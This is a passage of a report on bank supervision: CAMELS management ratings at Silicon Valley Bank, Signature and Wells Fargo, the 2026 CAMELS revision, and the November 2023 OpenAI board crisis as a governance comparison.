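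FDIC examiners lowered Signature's liquidity rating to 3 in 2017, but its composite rating stayed at 2 until 2023, according to a summary by the House Financial Services Committee (2023). The management rating stayed satisfactory until March 11, 2023, the day before the bank failed. The FDIC conceded that it should have lowered that rating to 3 more than a year earlier, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *FDIC Says Signature Oversight Hampered by Lack of New York Staff*. The agency cited the bank's recurring weaknesses in liquidity control, its unrestrained growth and its managers' slow response to criticism. The FDIC was considering an enforcement action but would not have taken one before the second quarter of 2023, JD Supra notes.

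Repeated criticism seems to have changed little at Signature. In the bank's last days, its managers could not fully work out how much cash it had. Silicon Valley Bank at least hired experienced risk officers after its examiners complained. But the FDIC did not give Signature a poor management rating until the bank's last day, so we cannot tell from this case whether an earlier one would have worked.

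### Was the judgment of management the right warning?

People who think examiners should weigh management heavily can read Silicon Valley Bank as a case in which supervisors had a correct warning and failed to use it. The governance faults in the letters help explain the losses. The bank had breached its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and the Federal Reserve reviewers found no evidence that managers had told the full board. In April 2022 managers dealt with the breach by assuming that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the bank's measured risk without changing its bond holdings. That October they changed the assumptions in a liquidity stress test that the bank kept failing. An independent risk department or a more demanding board might have stopped either change.

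Earlier action might also have limited the damage. The bank had $113 billion in assets at the end of 2020 and $209 billion a year later. If supervisors had lowered the management rating in February 2021 and restricted growth until the bank fixed its controls, it would probably have bought far fewer bonds.

Critics of this reading reply that examiners focused on process and overlooked the danger. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared the examinations to management consulting and wanted supervisors to concentrate on core financial risks. The Federal Reserve OIG partly agrees, concluding that the large-bank team concentrated on risk management and paid too little attention to the bank's deteriorating finances.

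Much of the record supports this criticism. The team put off an examination of interest-rate risk until 2023 because it prioritized governance and liquidity. In June 2022 the Federal Reserve's own surveillance staff, who screen banks' financial data, listed the company among those with the largest unrealized losses and put it on a watch list. Yet the August ratings letter described the bank's large holdings of cash and bonds as a source of safety. In November, examiners decided to lower the rating for sensitivity to market risk from 2 to 3. They planned to tell the bank in early 2023, but it failed first.

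Supervisors had similar blind spots at other banks. Gopalan and Granja (2024), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, studied CAMELS ratings before, during and after the rise in interest rates. Their data cover nearly every rating of a US commercial bank, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Supervisors downgraded the banks most exposed to rising rates, but only after the Federal Reserve had started raising them. Heavy reliance on uninsured deposits did not make a downgrade more likely. Losses on bonds classed as available for sale were more likely to lead to a downgrade than losses on bonds classed as held to maturity. Silicon Valley Bank was unusually exposed both to uninsured deposits and to losses on held-to-maturity bonds.

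In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Nguyen (2024) notes that only the ratings for liquidity and market risk reacted to banks' interest-rate exposure, so the management rating did not help with this risk. At Silicon Valley Bank, however, the management rating fell to 3 while the market-risk rating stayed at 2.

Gopalan and Granja also found that downgraded banks later reduced their interest-rate risk and held more liquid assets, so ratings can change what a bank does when they identify the right problem. According to Chicago Booth Review's *US Bank Regulators Could Have Averted $9 Billion in Losses*, the researchers credit supervisors with containing some of the risk but ask whether missing such a simple risk for so long is an indictment of the whole system.

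The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Examiners were right that the bank's managers could not control its risks, but they did not see which risk would cause it to fail. It is harder to judge whether the remedies they asked for would have saved the bank, though the critics have the better case that they would not have. In the May 2022 letter, examiners demanded plans. The draft memorandum covered the board, risk management, computer systems, liquidity, outside suppliers and internal audit, but had no separate heading for interest-rate risk. The bank could have complied with nearly all of it and still held the same bonds.

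The Federal Reserve reviewers wrote that in mid-2022 supervisors could have recommended an enforcement action limiting the bank's risk-taking while it repaired its controls. The bank already owned most of the bonds by then, so the most useful restriction would have been a ban on removing its remaining hedges. Supervisors could have justified that ban from the governance findings alone, without predicting how far interest rates would rise.

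## Wells Fargo: a growth limit imposed for poor governance

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, then the third-largest US bank, from growing until it was better run. The limit lasted more than seven years. It came only after the bank had harmed its customers, but it went further than the response to Silicon Valley Bank, whose governance supervisors criticized for years without restricting its size.

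### The scandal and the order

In September 2016 two federal agencies and the Los Angeles City Attorney fined Wells Fargo $185 million. They had found that the bank had opened roughly 1.5 million accounts without customers' permission between 2011 and 2015, according to The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank’s Growth*. Abuses in its car-loan and mortgage businesses became known later.

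The Federal Reserve Board acted on February 2, 2018, 17 months after the fines. Its *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) found that Wells Fargo had pursued sales and growth without ensuring that senior managers had an adequate system for managing risk. The company had not fully corrected weaknesses that supervisors had pointed out earlier. The order is based on these findings and does not mention a supervisory rating.

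The Federal Reserve's announcement, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), adds that the faulty system had kept serious problems from reaching the directors. The Federal Reserve wrote to every director that the board had not met its expectations, and criticized the former chief executive and a former lead director by name. Wells Fargo was to replace four directors within the year, though the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve’s Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* points out that the order itself did not require this. Paul, Weiss called the action unprecedented.

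### How the cap worked

The order limited Wells Fargo's total assets to their level on December 31, 2017, which was $1.95 trillion, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018). The Federal Reserve averaged the bank's assets over two quarters, so a brief rise would not break the limit. For example, if Wells Fargo had $1.90 trillion in one quarter and $1.99 trillion in the next, it would comply because the average is $1.945 trillion. The bank could keep taking deposits and making loans, but once it reached the limit, it had to shrink one business to expand another.

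The board had 60 days to submit a plan for improving its own work. It had to explain how directors would keep the company's strategy within its ability to manage risk, hold senior managers to account and make pay depend partly on risk management. It also had to ensure that the risk department had enough staff and authority, and that the people overseeing compliance could report to the board directly. A second plan, due at the same time, covered compliance and operational risk (the risk of harm from failed procedures, staff or systems). The board had to report its progress every quarter.

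The order set out four steps for removing the cap:

1. Wells Fargo submits both plans.
2. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the Federal Reserve's director of supervision accept them in writing.
3. Wells Fargo carries out the plans, and an outside expert reviews the results to the San Francisco bank's satisfaction.
4. The San Francisco bank confirms in writing, with the director's agreement, that Wells Fargo has met every condition.

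The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had to approve the outside expert. To end the rest of the order, Wells Fargo needed a second outside review of whether the improvements worked and would last. If progress was too slow, the Board of Governors could add restrictions.

The Board of Governors itself decided to remove the cap. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, Jerome Powell, who became chair days after the order, had promised in 2018 that the full Board would vote before removing it. In the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order*, dated May 30, 2025, the Board found that Wells Fargo had met the conditions. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced the decision on June 3 and said it had studied the outside reviews and made its own assessment of the company's governance. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on March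 5, 2026.

### What the cap cost

Wells Fargo at first expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, the Oman Observer reported. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Is Now One of the Costliest Bank Penalties* (2020) estimated that the bank had missed out on roughly $4 billion by August 2020. By the time the cap ended, the total was about $39 billion by one measure, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth*. These estimates depend on how much Wells Fargo would have grown without the cap, which nobody can observe, and the bank might have lost customers because of the scandal anyway.

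From the end of 2017 to early 2025, other large US banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8%, while Wells Fargo's barely changed, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor who co-wrote a study of the cap, said in InsuranceNewsNet's *What’s next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* that Wells Fargo lost 2.2% of aggregate bank deposits because of it. The bank had $2.15 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, about seven months after the cap ended. In the last quarter of that year, its assets grew faster than those of any of the other seven US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system, according to *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*.

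How much the cap hurt the bank depended on the economy. In the second quarter of 2020, after interest rates had fallen sharply, the bank's net interest income dropped 18%. Its finance chief estimated that the damage might have been half as large without the cap, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard*. More than five years into the cap, chief executive Charlie Scharf said that it was "not a material limitation" at the time because of trends in deposits and loan demand, but added, "It has been and it will be again," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*. The financial pressure on the bank to fix its governance therefore varied for reasons unrelated to its governance.

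The cap could also have hurt borrowers. During the pandemic the Federal Reserve stopped counting loans from two emergency programs toward the cap, so that Wells Fargo could lend more to small businesses, Dodd Frank Update reported.

### Whether it worked, and why it took so long

The evidence that Wells Fargo's controls improved comes mostly from the supervisors who decided whether to lift the cap, and from the outside experts whose reviews they relied on. In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2025) credited managers, the board and strict supervision for the repairs. Nobody can separate the cap's effect from other causes, because Wells Fargo also changed its chief executive and several directors, it was under orders from two other agencies, and no similar bank went through such a scandal without a cap.

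Opponents of lifting the cap pointed to continuing misconduct. Warren argued that recent cases showed the bank had not made meaningful reforms. House Financial Services Committee Democrats sent the Federal Reserve a list of later penalties, including a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. These cases show that an asset cap does not prevent misconduct, but they are weaker evidence about whether controls were improving, because penalties often concern conduct from years before.

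Other critics blamed the Federal Reserve for the delay. Under the original timetable, the first outside review was due by September 30, 2018, less than eight months after the order. Campbell reports in *Wells shed its asset cap* that Karen Petrou, a banking consultant, argued that if Wells Fargo kept failing to comply, supervisors should have increased the penalty to force faster action. The order gave the Board of Governors the power to do that. If the bank was instead ready much earlier, the cap lasted too long.

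The test for lifting the cap was also vague. The order listed the steps clearly but did not define what would make a plan "acceptable" or a review satisfactory. In public, the Federal Reserve said only that the cap would last until the bank "sufficiently improves its governance and controls". That left the bank's growth prospects uncertain indefinitely, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a company can meet a numerical target for governance without becoming better run. But the Federal Reserve could have raised the limit in stages as the bank completed each part of the work. That would have rewarded progress and made it visible to outsiders.

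### What a poor management rating triggers

A management rating of 3 or worse has legal consequences of its own, although the Federal Reserve did not need one to limit Wells Fargo's growth. The milder consequences are more or less automatic. A small bank loses the 18-month interval between examinations, which also requires it to be well capitalized and free of enforcement orders, as Gaul and colleagues note. A bank with such a rating generally pays more for deposit insurance, because the FDIC's pricing depends partly on the rating. It also stops counting as "well managed", so its parent company may need the Federal Reserve's approval to buy other financial firms or enter new financial businesses. The Federal Reserve has recently loosened the "well managed" test for large holding companies.

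The stronger consequences depend on a supervisor's decision and come from two sections of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. Section 8(b), reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*, says a supervisor may treat a bank as engaging in an "unsafe or unsound practice" if it does not correct a poor rating for management, asset quality, earnings or liquidity. The supervisor can then bring charges, with a hearing normally 30 to 60 days later. If the supervisor proves its case or the bank consents, the supervisor can order the bank to correct the problem, limit its activities or growth, and make it hire qualified managers. The Federal Reserve used the same section to limit Wells Fargo's growth.

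The OCC and FDIC have since narrowed the general meaning of "unsafe or unsound practice". Their rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force since November 2, 2026, limits the term to imprudent conduct that has materially harmed a bank's finances, is likely to do so, or puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The statute still lists an uncorrected management rating as a ground for action, though the two agencies may now be less willing to use it.

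Section 38 sorts banks into five categories by capital and restricts those with too little. Section 38(g), in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, lets a supervisor treat a bank as one category lower. The OCC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), which applies the law to national banks, allows this when a bank has not fixed the problems behind a poor management rating. The supervisor must first give the bank notice and a chance for a hearing.

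| Bank's actual category | What the supervisor may do |
|---|---|
| Well capitalized | Reclassify it as adequately capitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | Apply limits for undercapitalized banks, such as those on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
| Undercapitalized | Apply measures for significantly undercapitalized banks, such as dismissing directors or making the bank raise capital |

The OCC cannot use this power to move a bank into the lowest category, critically undercapitalized.

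Section 38(g) has the least effect while a bank still has plenty of capital, which is when a management rating could give the earliest warning. Lakeside, the invented bank with a 4 for management, is well capitalized, so under section 38(g) its supervisor could only reclassify it as adequately capitalized. That would not limit its property lending, and the supervisor would have to use section 8(b) to do so. By the time a bank's capital has fallen far enough for section 38(g) to have much effect, its accounts already show the trouble.

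The law also gives supervisors more discretion over poor management than over low capital. An undercapitalized bank must generally stop growing until its supervisor accepts a plan to restore its capital. If a bank becomes critically undercapitalized, the supervisor has 90 days to close it, place it under outside control or document why another course is better. If a bank has a poor management rating, the supervisor "may" act under section 8(b) or 38(g), but can also wait.

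### What made the judgment actionable

Legal authority and written findings were not enough at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's poor management rating could also have supported a growth limit under section 8(b) if it did not correct its faults, but supervisors never imposed one. At Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve added an enforceable growth limit and a procedure for ending it.

The restriction was easy to check because it used a figure that Wells Fargo already reported every quarter. People could tell whether the bank was within its limit without agreeing on whether its board had become more effective. A similar limit on an AI developer would need a measure that outsiders could check as easily. The procedure for lifting the restriction gave the bank a reason to improve its governance and named the officials who would judge the improvements, though it left them to decide how much improvement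 was enough.

Wells Fargo's consent also made the order much easier to impose. Every director signed it, and the company gave up its right to a hearing and its right to challenge the order in court. After the fines and the public scandal, the company would have struggled to argue that it was well run. A supervisor who sought the same limit on a profitable bank before any customers had suffered would probably face more resistance, and would have to prove the case at a hearing with less evidence of harm.

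## The 2026 revision of CAMELS and the dispute over rating management

A poor management rating can raise a bank's insurance costs, delay its acquisitions and give its supervisor grounds for an enforcement order. Bankers have long argued that examiners give such ratings for faults that do not threaten the bank. In 2026 the FFIEC revised CAMELS for the first time in 30 years, partly to address that complaint. It published a proposal on May 19, took comments until August 17 and announced a final version on December 4.

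### Three versions of the text

The final version is only a recommendation. Each supervisor must adopt it separately, and the FFIEC named no agency that had done so when it announced the revision. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal soon, according to Newsroom America, and its examiners will use the old system until that process ends.

In its announcement, the FFIEC describes the final text only in general terms. It does not say whether it removed "special consideration", which management factors it kept, or how it worded the material financial risk test, its proposed condition for most poor management ratings. The May proposal in the Federal Register is specific on all three, but the FFIEC may have changed it after reading the comments.

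| | 1996 text | May 2026 proposal | December 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management's weight in the composite | "Special consideration" | No special consideration | Not mentioned |
| Factors for rating management | Twelve, and examiners may add others | Eight, and examiners may add others only in exceptional circumstances or if business practices evolve | "Clear, specific factors", not listed |
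| Management rating of 3 | Managers may control significant risks inadequately | Weak risk management results in material financial risk, or the bank has unreliable reports, unprotected assets or significant legal violations | Ratings focus on what materially affects a bank's finances and risks |
| Composite rating of 4 | Unsafe practices or conditions | Deficient financial performance | Not mentioned |

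The FFIEC proposed to delete the phrase "special consideration" because examiners could read it as making the other five components less important. FDIC chairman Travis Hill described the aim more directly, as reducing the management rating's influence on the composite. The deletion would not cap that influence, because examiners could still give some components more weight than others. An examiner who thinks a bank's managers are its main problem could still let the management rating decide the composite.

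The revision would remove four of the twelve management factors: management depth and succession, the response to auditors' and supervisors' recommendations, service to the community, and the bank's overall performance, which the other ratings already cover. The remaining eight include board oversight, internal controls, legal compliance, and whether one person has too much authority.

The second deletion is the hardest to defend, because the FDIC cited a slow response to criticism among the reasons it should have downgraded Signature Bank's management sooner. Kansas bank commissioner David Herndon objected to dropping both responsiveness to criticism and succession, according to American Banker's *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (2026).

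The proposal would also limit the effect of specialty reviews, which are separate examinations of areas such as computer systems, consumer protection and money laundering controls. Their findings would count only if they affected a bank's overall finances, posed material financial risk or showed significant legal violations. Two years before Silicon Valley Bank failed, examiners nearly lowered its management rating because of poor results in a review of its computer systems. Those results alone might not have met the proposed standard.

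### What counts as material financial risk

The FFIEC did not define "material financial risk" in the proposal. Banking Dive reported that the comments, about 80 of them, overwhelmingly asked for more detail on what the term meant. California's regulator called the omission "glaring" because the ratings have such serious consequences. William Mellin, who heads a credit union association in New York, pointed out that an undefined term could preserve the examiner discretion that the FFIEC wanted to limit.

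How examiners judge Lakeside, the invented bank with strong finances and a 4 for management, depends heavily on the definition of material financial risk. Suppose the bank has $240 million in capital and $800 million in loans to property developers. If prices fell and it lost a tenth of those loans, the $80 million loss would wipe out a third of its capital. One examiner could reasonably call that a material financial risk, made worse by a chief executive who approves the largest loans alone and a board that sees the figures three months late. Another could answer that nearly every borrower is paying and the bank has ample capital, so weak management has not resulted in any material risk.

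The first examiner could still give Lakeside a 3 or a 4 for management. The second would have to give it a 2. All six component ratings would then be a 1 or a 2, and the composite would probably be a 2 or even a 1, so Lakeside could keep its 18-month interval between examinations.

The wording does not require a bank to have lost money, since a risk can be material before any loss occurs. But the phrase "resulting in" could lead examiners to wait for a visible effect. In a comment that American Banker quotes, James Hunsanger, an executive at a Michigan credit union, suggested a clearer rule that would let examiners act on objective evidence that a weakness is "reasonably likely" to create material financial risk if nobody fixes it. The OCC and FDIC already use similar language in their new definition of an unsafe or unsound practice, which includes conduct likely to cause material harm. The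 Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents small banks, preferred to replace the phrase with "material safety and soundness concern", a broader term that would leave examiners more room for judgment.

Under the proposed definitions, poor management could still bring a profitable bank down to a composite of 3, although American Banker reported that the proposal would prevent a poor management rating alone from downgrading an otherwise strong bank. A bank can receive a 3 either for unsatisfactory financial performance or for inadequate risk management that results in material financial risk. Poor management could hardly bring the bank down to a 4, because the proposed definition of a 4 requires deficient financial performance.

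### The case against a heavy management rating

The agencies found that the management rating has influenced the composite more than any other component has. This supports the complaint that management weighs heavily in the composite, but does not necessarily show that it weighs too heavily. The agencies did not publish how large its influence was, or how often a poor management rating alone lowered a bank's composite.

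Under the 1996 text, examiners were supposed to give management extra emphasis, so the management rating's influence on the composite may only show that they followed instructions. The management rating also reflects findings about loans, capital and earnings, so it would move with the composite even if examiners gave it no extra weight. It would be more useful to know how many banks with good financial ratings received a composite of 3 because of their managers, and what happened to those banks afterwards.

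The Bank Policy Institute, the lobby group that complains of a "runaway M", argues that examiners use the management rating to dictate how banks operate. A bank that resists an examiner's instructions can receive a poor rating, however strong its finances. The institute expects a bank with strong financial results to be well managed.

That expectation is often right, but it was badly wrong at Silicon Valley Bank. It also conflicts with Gilbert and colleagues' evidence that a management rating worse than the composite can predict a downgrade. Most banks with such a rating kept their good composites, so the institute has a fair point about the burden on sound banks. The FFIEC asked in May whether examiners should need extra justification to give a poor management rating to a bank whose other ratings are all satisfactory. If the final text includes that requirement, it will discourage the kind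 of rating best supported by evidence as an early warning.

The complaint about subjectivity has better evidence, since Agarwal and colleagues found that a bank's rating depends partly on which examiner it is assigned. But they also found that examiners' judgment adds useful information. Their work therefore supports removing "special consideration" but not eliminating the management rating, which is the remedy the Bank Policy Institute prefers.

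#### Double counting

According to Morgan Lewis, Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, has argued that the existing system counts management more than once. Under the 1996 text, examiners consider how well managers control risk when rating each of the other five components, then rate management separately and give that rating special consideration in the composite. At Lakeside, the late figures on property lending could lower the ratings for both asset quality and management, then count again when the examiner sets the composite.

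Repetition of this kind can make one fault look like several, but some faults appear only once, such as Lakeside's lack of a deputy who could replace its chief executive. That fault has no obvious place in a rating of the bank's capital or loans. If examiners could not record it under management, they might have nowhere in the ratings to record it.

The FFIEC proposed to reduce the overlap by removing broad language about managers' abilities from the other five components. Examiners rating liquidity, for instance, would look at specific practices such as cash flow forecasts and emergency funding plans. The Bank Policy Institute would instead drop the management component, or replace it with one on operational risks and internal controls. Either change would reduce double counting, but if the FFIEC made both, examiners would have little room to lower a bank's rating for a weak board or a dominant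 chief executive until the damage appeared in the accounts.

#### Secrecy and legal standing

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) notes that CAMELS ratings are confidential and that banks generally cannot challenge them in public. This secrecy covers all six components but matters most for management, because outsiders can estimate a bank's capital rating from its published accounts but have little information with which to check a judgment of its directors. A bank that believes an examiner has treated it unfairly can't easily show this to anyone else.

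Secrecy also hides lenient ratings, such as Silicon Valley Bank's satisfactory management rating. Giving management less weight would not solve either problem. Better appeals might help with unfair ratings. Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026) describes separate changes by the FDIC, and proposals by the OCC, to make appeals more independent. The agencies have also proposed loosening the rules on how banks may share confidential supervisory information.

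Supervisors created the ratings as an internal tool for deciding which banks needed attention, but the ratings now carry automatic legal and financial consequences. According to American Banker, Peter Sullivan, general counsel of Flagstar Bank, raised the more basic objection that agencies may not attach binding consequences to standards that never went through formal rulemaking. The FFIEC did ask for public comments in 2026, but it calls CAMELS a recommendation, not a rule.

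Sullivan wanted the agencies either to complete the formal process or to make the ratings an internal tool again. Under the second option, a poor management rating would no longer have automatic consequences, and supervisors would have to justify each restriction separately. The OCC's planned proposal might address part of the objection if the OCC adopts the new system as a formal rule.

### Warnings before losses

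Supporters of the management rating reply that management failures come before losses. Rossi, who draws on the 2008 financial crisis, wants regulators to specify the criteria for judging managers instead of weakening the rating. Susana Soriano of the Illinois banking regulator wrote, according to Banking Dive, that the quality of a bank's management largely determines each of the other CAMELS components. Sean Vanatta, a historian of bank supervision at the University of Glasgow, argued that supervision has been most valuable when supervisors acted on risks that were still ambiguous and not yet material.

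These arguments describe what examiners can do at their best. The old system allowed early warnings, but examiners often did not give them, particularly at fast-growing banks. A higher threshold would probably make early warnings even rarer.

Under the proposed test, Silicon Valley Bank's examiners could more easily have defended their decision to keep the management rating at 2 in May 2021, before weak controls had harmed the bank.

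By the middle of 2022, however, the test might have helped. Examiners were concentrating on governance while the bank's bonds lost value. If they had needed to connect poor management to a material financial risk, they might have looked harder at the bonds. So although the test could make it harder for examiners to give an early warning, it could also make a later warning more precise.

The FFIEC acknowledged some of this danger in May, writing that managers might neglect controls that no longer affect their ratings and that delays in fixing risks could lead to losses. It expected these costs to be modest. It also cited Kupiec and colleagues (2017), who found that banks increased their lending much more slowly after a downgrade, as evidence of a benefit: fewer downgrades over minor paperwork could mean more credit for borrowers. At a bank like Lakeside, though, a downgrade should slow lending.

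The dispute is partly political. President Trump's appointees lead the federal agencies, and Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FFIEC. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and John Hickenlooper warned that the changes would "invite more bank failures". Their *Letter to FFIEC CAMELS Proposal* (2026), published by Hickenlooper's office, describes the proposal as the latest in a string of deregulatory measures.

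State regulators took mixed positions. Those in Kansas, Illinois and California criticized the weaker role for management. But the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (2026), which represents regulators from every state, wrote with two similar groups that the proposal met high standards "at its core". The three groups asked the FFIEC to make sure examiners could still identify management problems early, and to keep legal compliance in the ratings.

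Banks also disagree among themselves. Large banks' lobbyists want to go further than the FFIEC. The Independent Community Bankers of America worries that a single test could reduce scrutiny of the institutions that most endanger the financial system, and it asked for a standard that varies with a bank's size and complexity.

### Could examiners measure management better?

*In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* (Scott, 2026) argues that regulators should keep judging managers but agree on how to do it. They would work with banks and others to develop rules for what counts as evidence, a common method of analysis, and examples of useful measures.

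Lakeside's examiners already have some material for this. They could record how many months an auditor's request goes unanswered, how old the figures are when directors see them, and what share of large loans one person approves. Examiners who used the same measures would probably disagree less, and the bank would know what it had to improve. Such measures would also partly meet the demand for objectivity without making examiners wait for financial damage.

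However, managers can improve a measure without improving the bank, as Silicon Valley Bank's managers did when they changed an assumption about deposits and kept the bonds. Counts of faults can also mislead, because examiners who spend more hours at a bank tend to find more. Examiners would still need to judge what the numbers meant, and regulators would need to test which measures predict trouble before giving them much weight.

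### Related changes at the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC

The CAMELS revision followed a similar change to the Federal Reserve's ratings of large holding companies. Each company receives separate grades for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, according to Orrick's *Fed Finalizes Changes to the Supervisory Rating Framework*. Before the change, a company lost its "well managed" status if any one grade was deficient. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve decided to let a company keep that status with one deficient-1 grade, the second-lowest.

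Bowman said ratings should reflect a company's overall soundness and "not just isolated deficiencies in a single component", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). FindKnowDo's *Fed Finalizes Revisions to Rating System for Large Financial Institutions* quotes Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr's objection that the change would weaken oversight of large banks and make the banking system more vulnerable.

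The change treats governance as one of three components, although poor governance can eventually damage the other two. If the only deficient grade Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had in 2022 was its deficient-1 for governance and controls, it would have kept its well-managed status under the new rule and avoided one of the few automatic consequences in the case.

The OCC and FDIC took a third step on August 27, 2026, when they finalized a joint rule on examinations. The rule narrows the meaning of "unsafe or unsound practice" and sets common standards for "matters requiring attention", the written findings that banks must correct. The OCC (2026) announced that examiners would prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. In *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs*, the law firm Cooley expects fewer such findings,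 and fewer that lead to enforcement.

The rule could affect management ratings even before any agency adopts the new CAMELS text. Examiners will have less evidence for a downgrade because there will be fewer written findings about weak controls. If the agencies keep the May proposal's list of factors, a bank's failure to respond to those findings will also no longer be a separate reason to lower its rating.

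The Federal Reserve did not join the August rule, so the rule does not cover Fed-supervised banks like Silicon Valley Bank. It does cover banks like Signature, which had a different supervisor.

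## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. Outsiders knew little at the time, but they know much more now because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in 2024 and most of the people involved have since testified under oath.

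### A business controlled by a nonprofit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to build advanced AI safely and for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money, capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit's board in control. Directors owed their loyalty to the mission. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley later testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this worked only if its leaders kept the board informed. A bank's directors also depend on managers for information, but bank examiners check what the managers tell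 them, and OpenAI had no examiners.

### The dismissal and the return

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 17, 2023 | The board dismisses Altman and removes Brockman as a director. Brockman quits. Chief technology officer Mira Murati becomes interim chief executive. |
| November 19 | Murati has tried to rehire Altman. The board replaces her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. |
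| November 20 | Most of OpenAI's employees sign a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigns and reinstates Altman. Sutskever signs it too. |
| November 21 | The board agrees to take Altman back. |
| November 29 | Altman formally returns. The new board is Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. |
| March 8, 2024 | OpenAI publishes the findings of an outside review, and Altman rejoins the board. |

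The board's public statement, quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for directors to do their job. The statement gave no examples. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, even Shear, whom the board had just hired, threatened to resign unless directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

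The staff letter decided the outcome because employees could leave and take most of the company's value with them, while investors could not vote the directors out. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever testified he changed sides to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw a review of the crisis. OpenAI (2023) announced on December 8 that the two had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people.

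According to the summary that OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the old board's statement had described its reasons accurately and that the board had acted within its discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. The dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, according to the summary, rather than from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.

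Outsiders cannot check those conclusions. OODA Loop (2024) referred to an investigation report that OpenAI had chosen not to publish, but Tech Brew later wrote that the investigation never produced a written report. Altman told the New Yorker that he believed every director who joined after his return had been briefed orally on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*.

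### What the lawsuit revealed

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. On May 18 an advisory jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed the claims, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman*. The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled the board.

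The testimony fills in much of what the board's statement left out. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, with no single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about such concerns for about a year. Altman rejected these accounts under oath and said he was honest and trustworthy.

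Some of the complaints concerned safety. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Former director Shivon Zilis said the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The New Yorker reported that Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of a model in India before a required safety review was complete. McCauley learned of the release from an employee as she left the meeting.

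Several of these witnesses had reasons to be unfriendly to Altman. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, while Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies. But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, which makes her criticism of him more credible.

### Was the board doing its job?

The case that the board was doing its job is that it had to judge whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission, and several senior people had told its members that the chief executive's word was unreliable. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and misled people about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts. WilmerHale's finding that the board had given its reasons accurately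 also supports the board's case.

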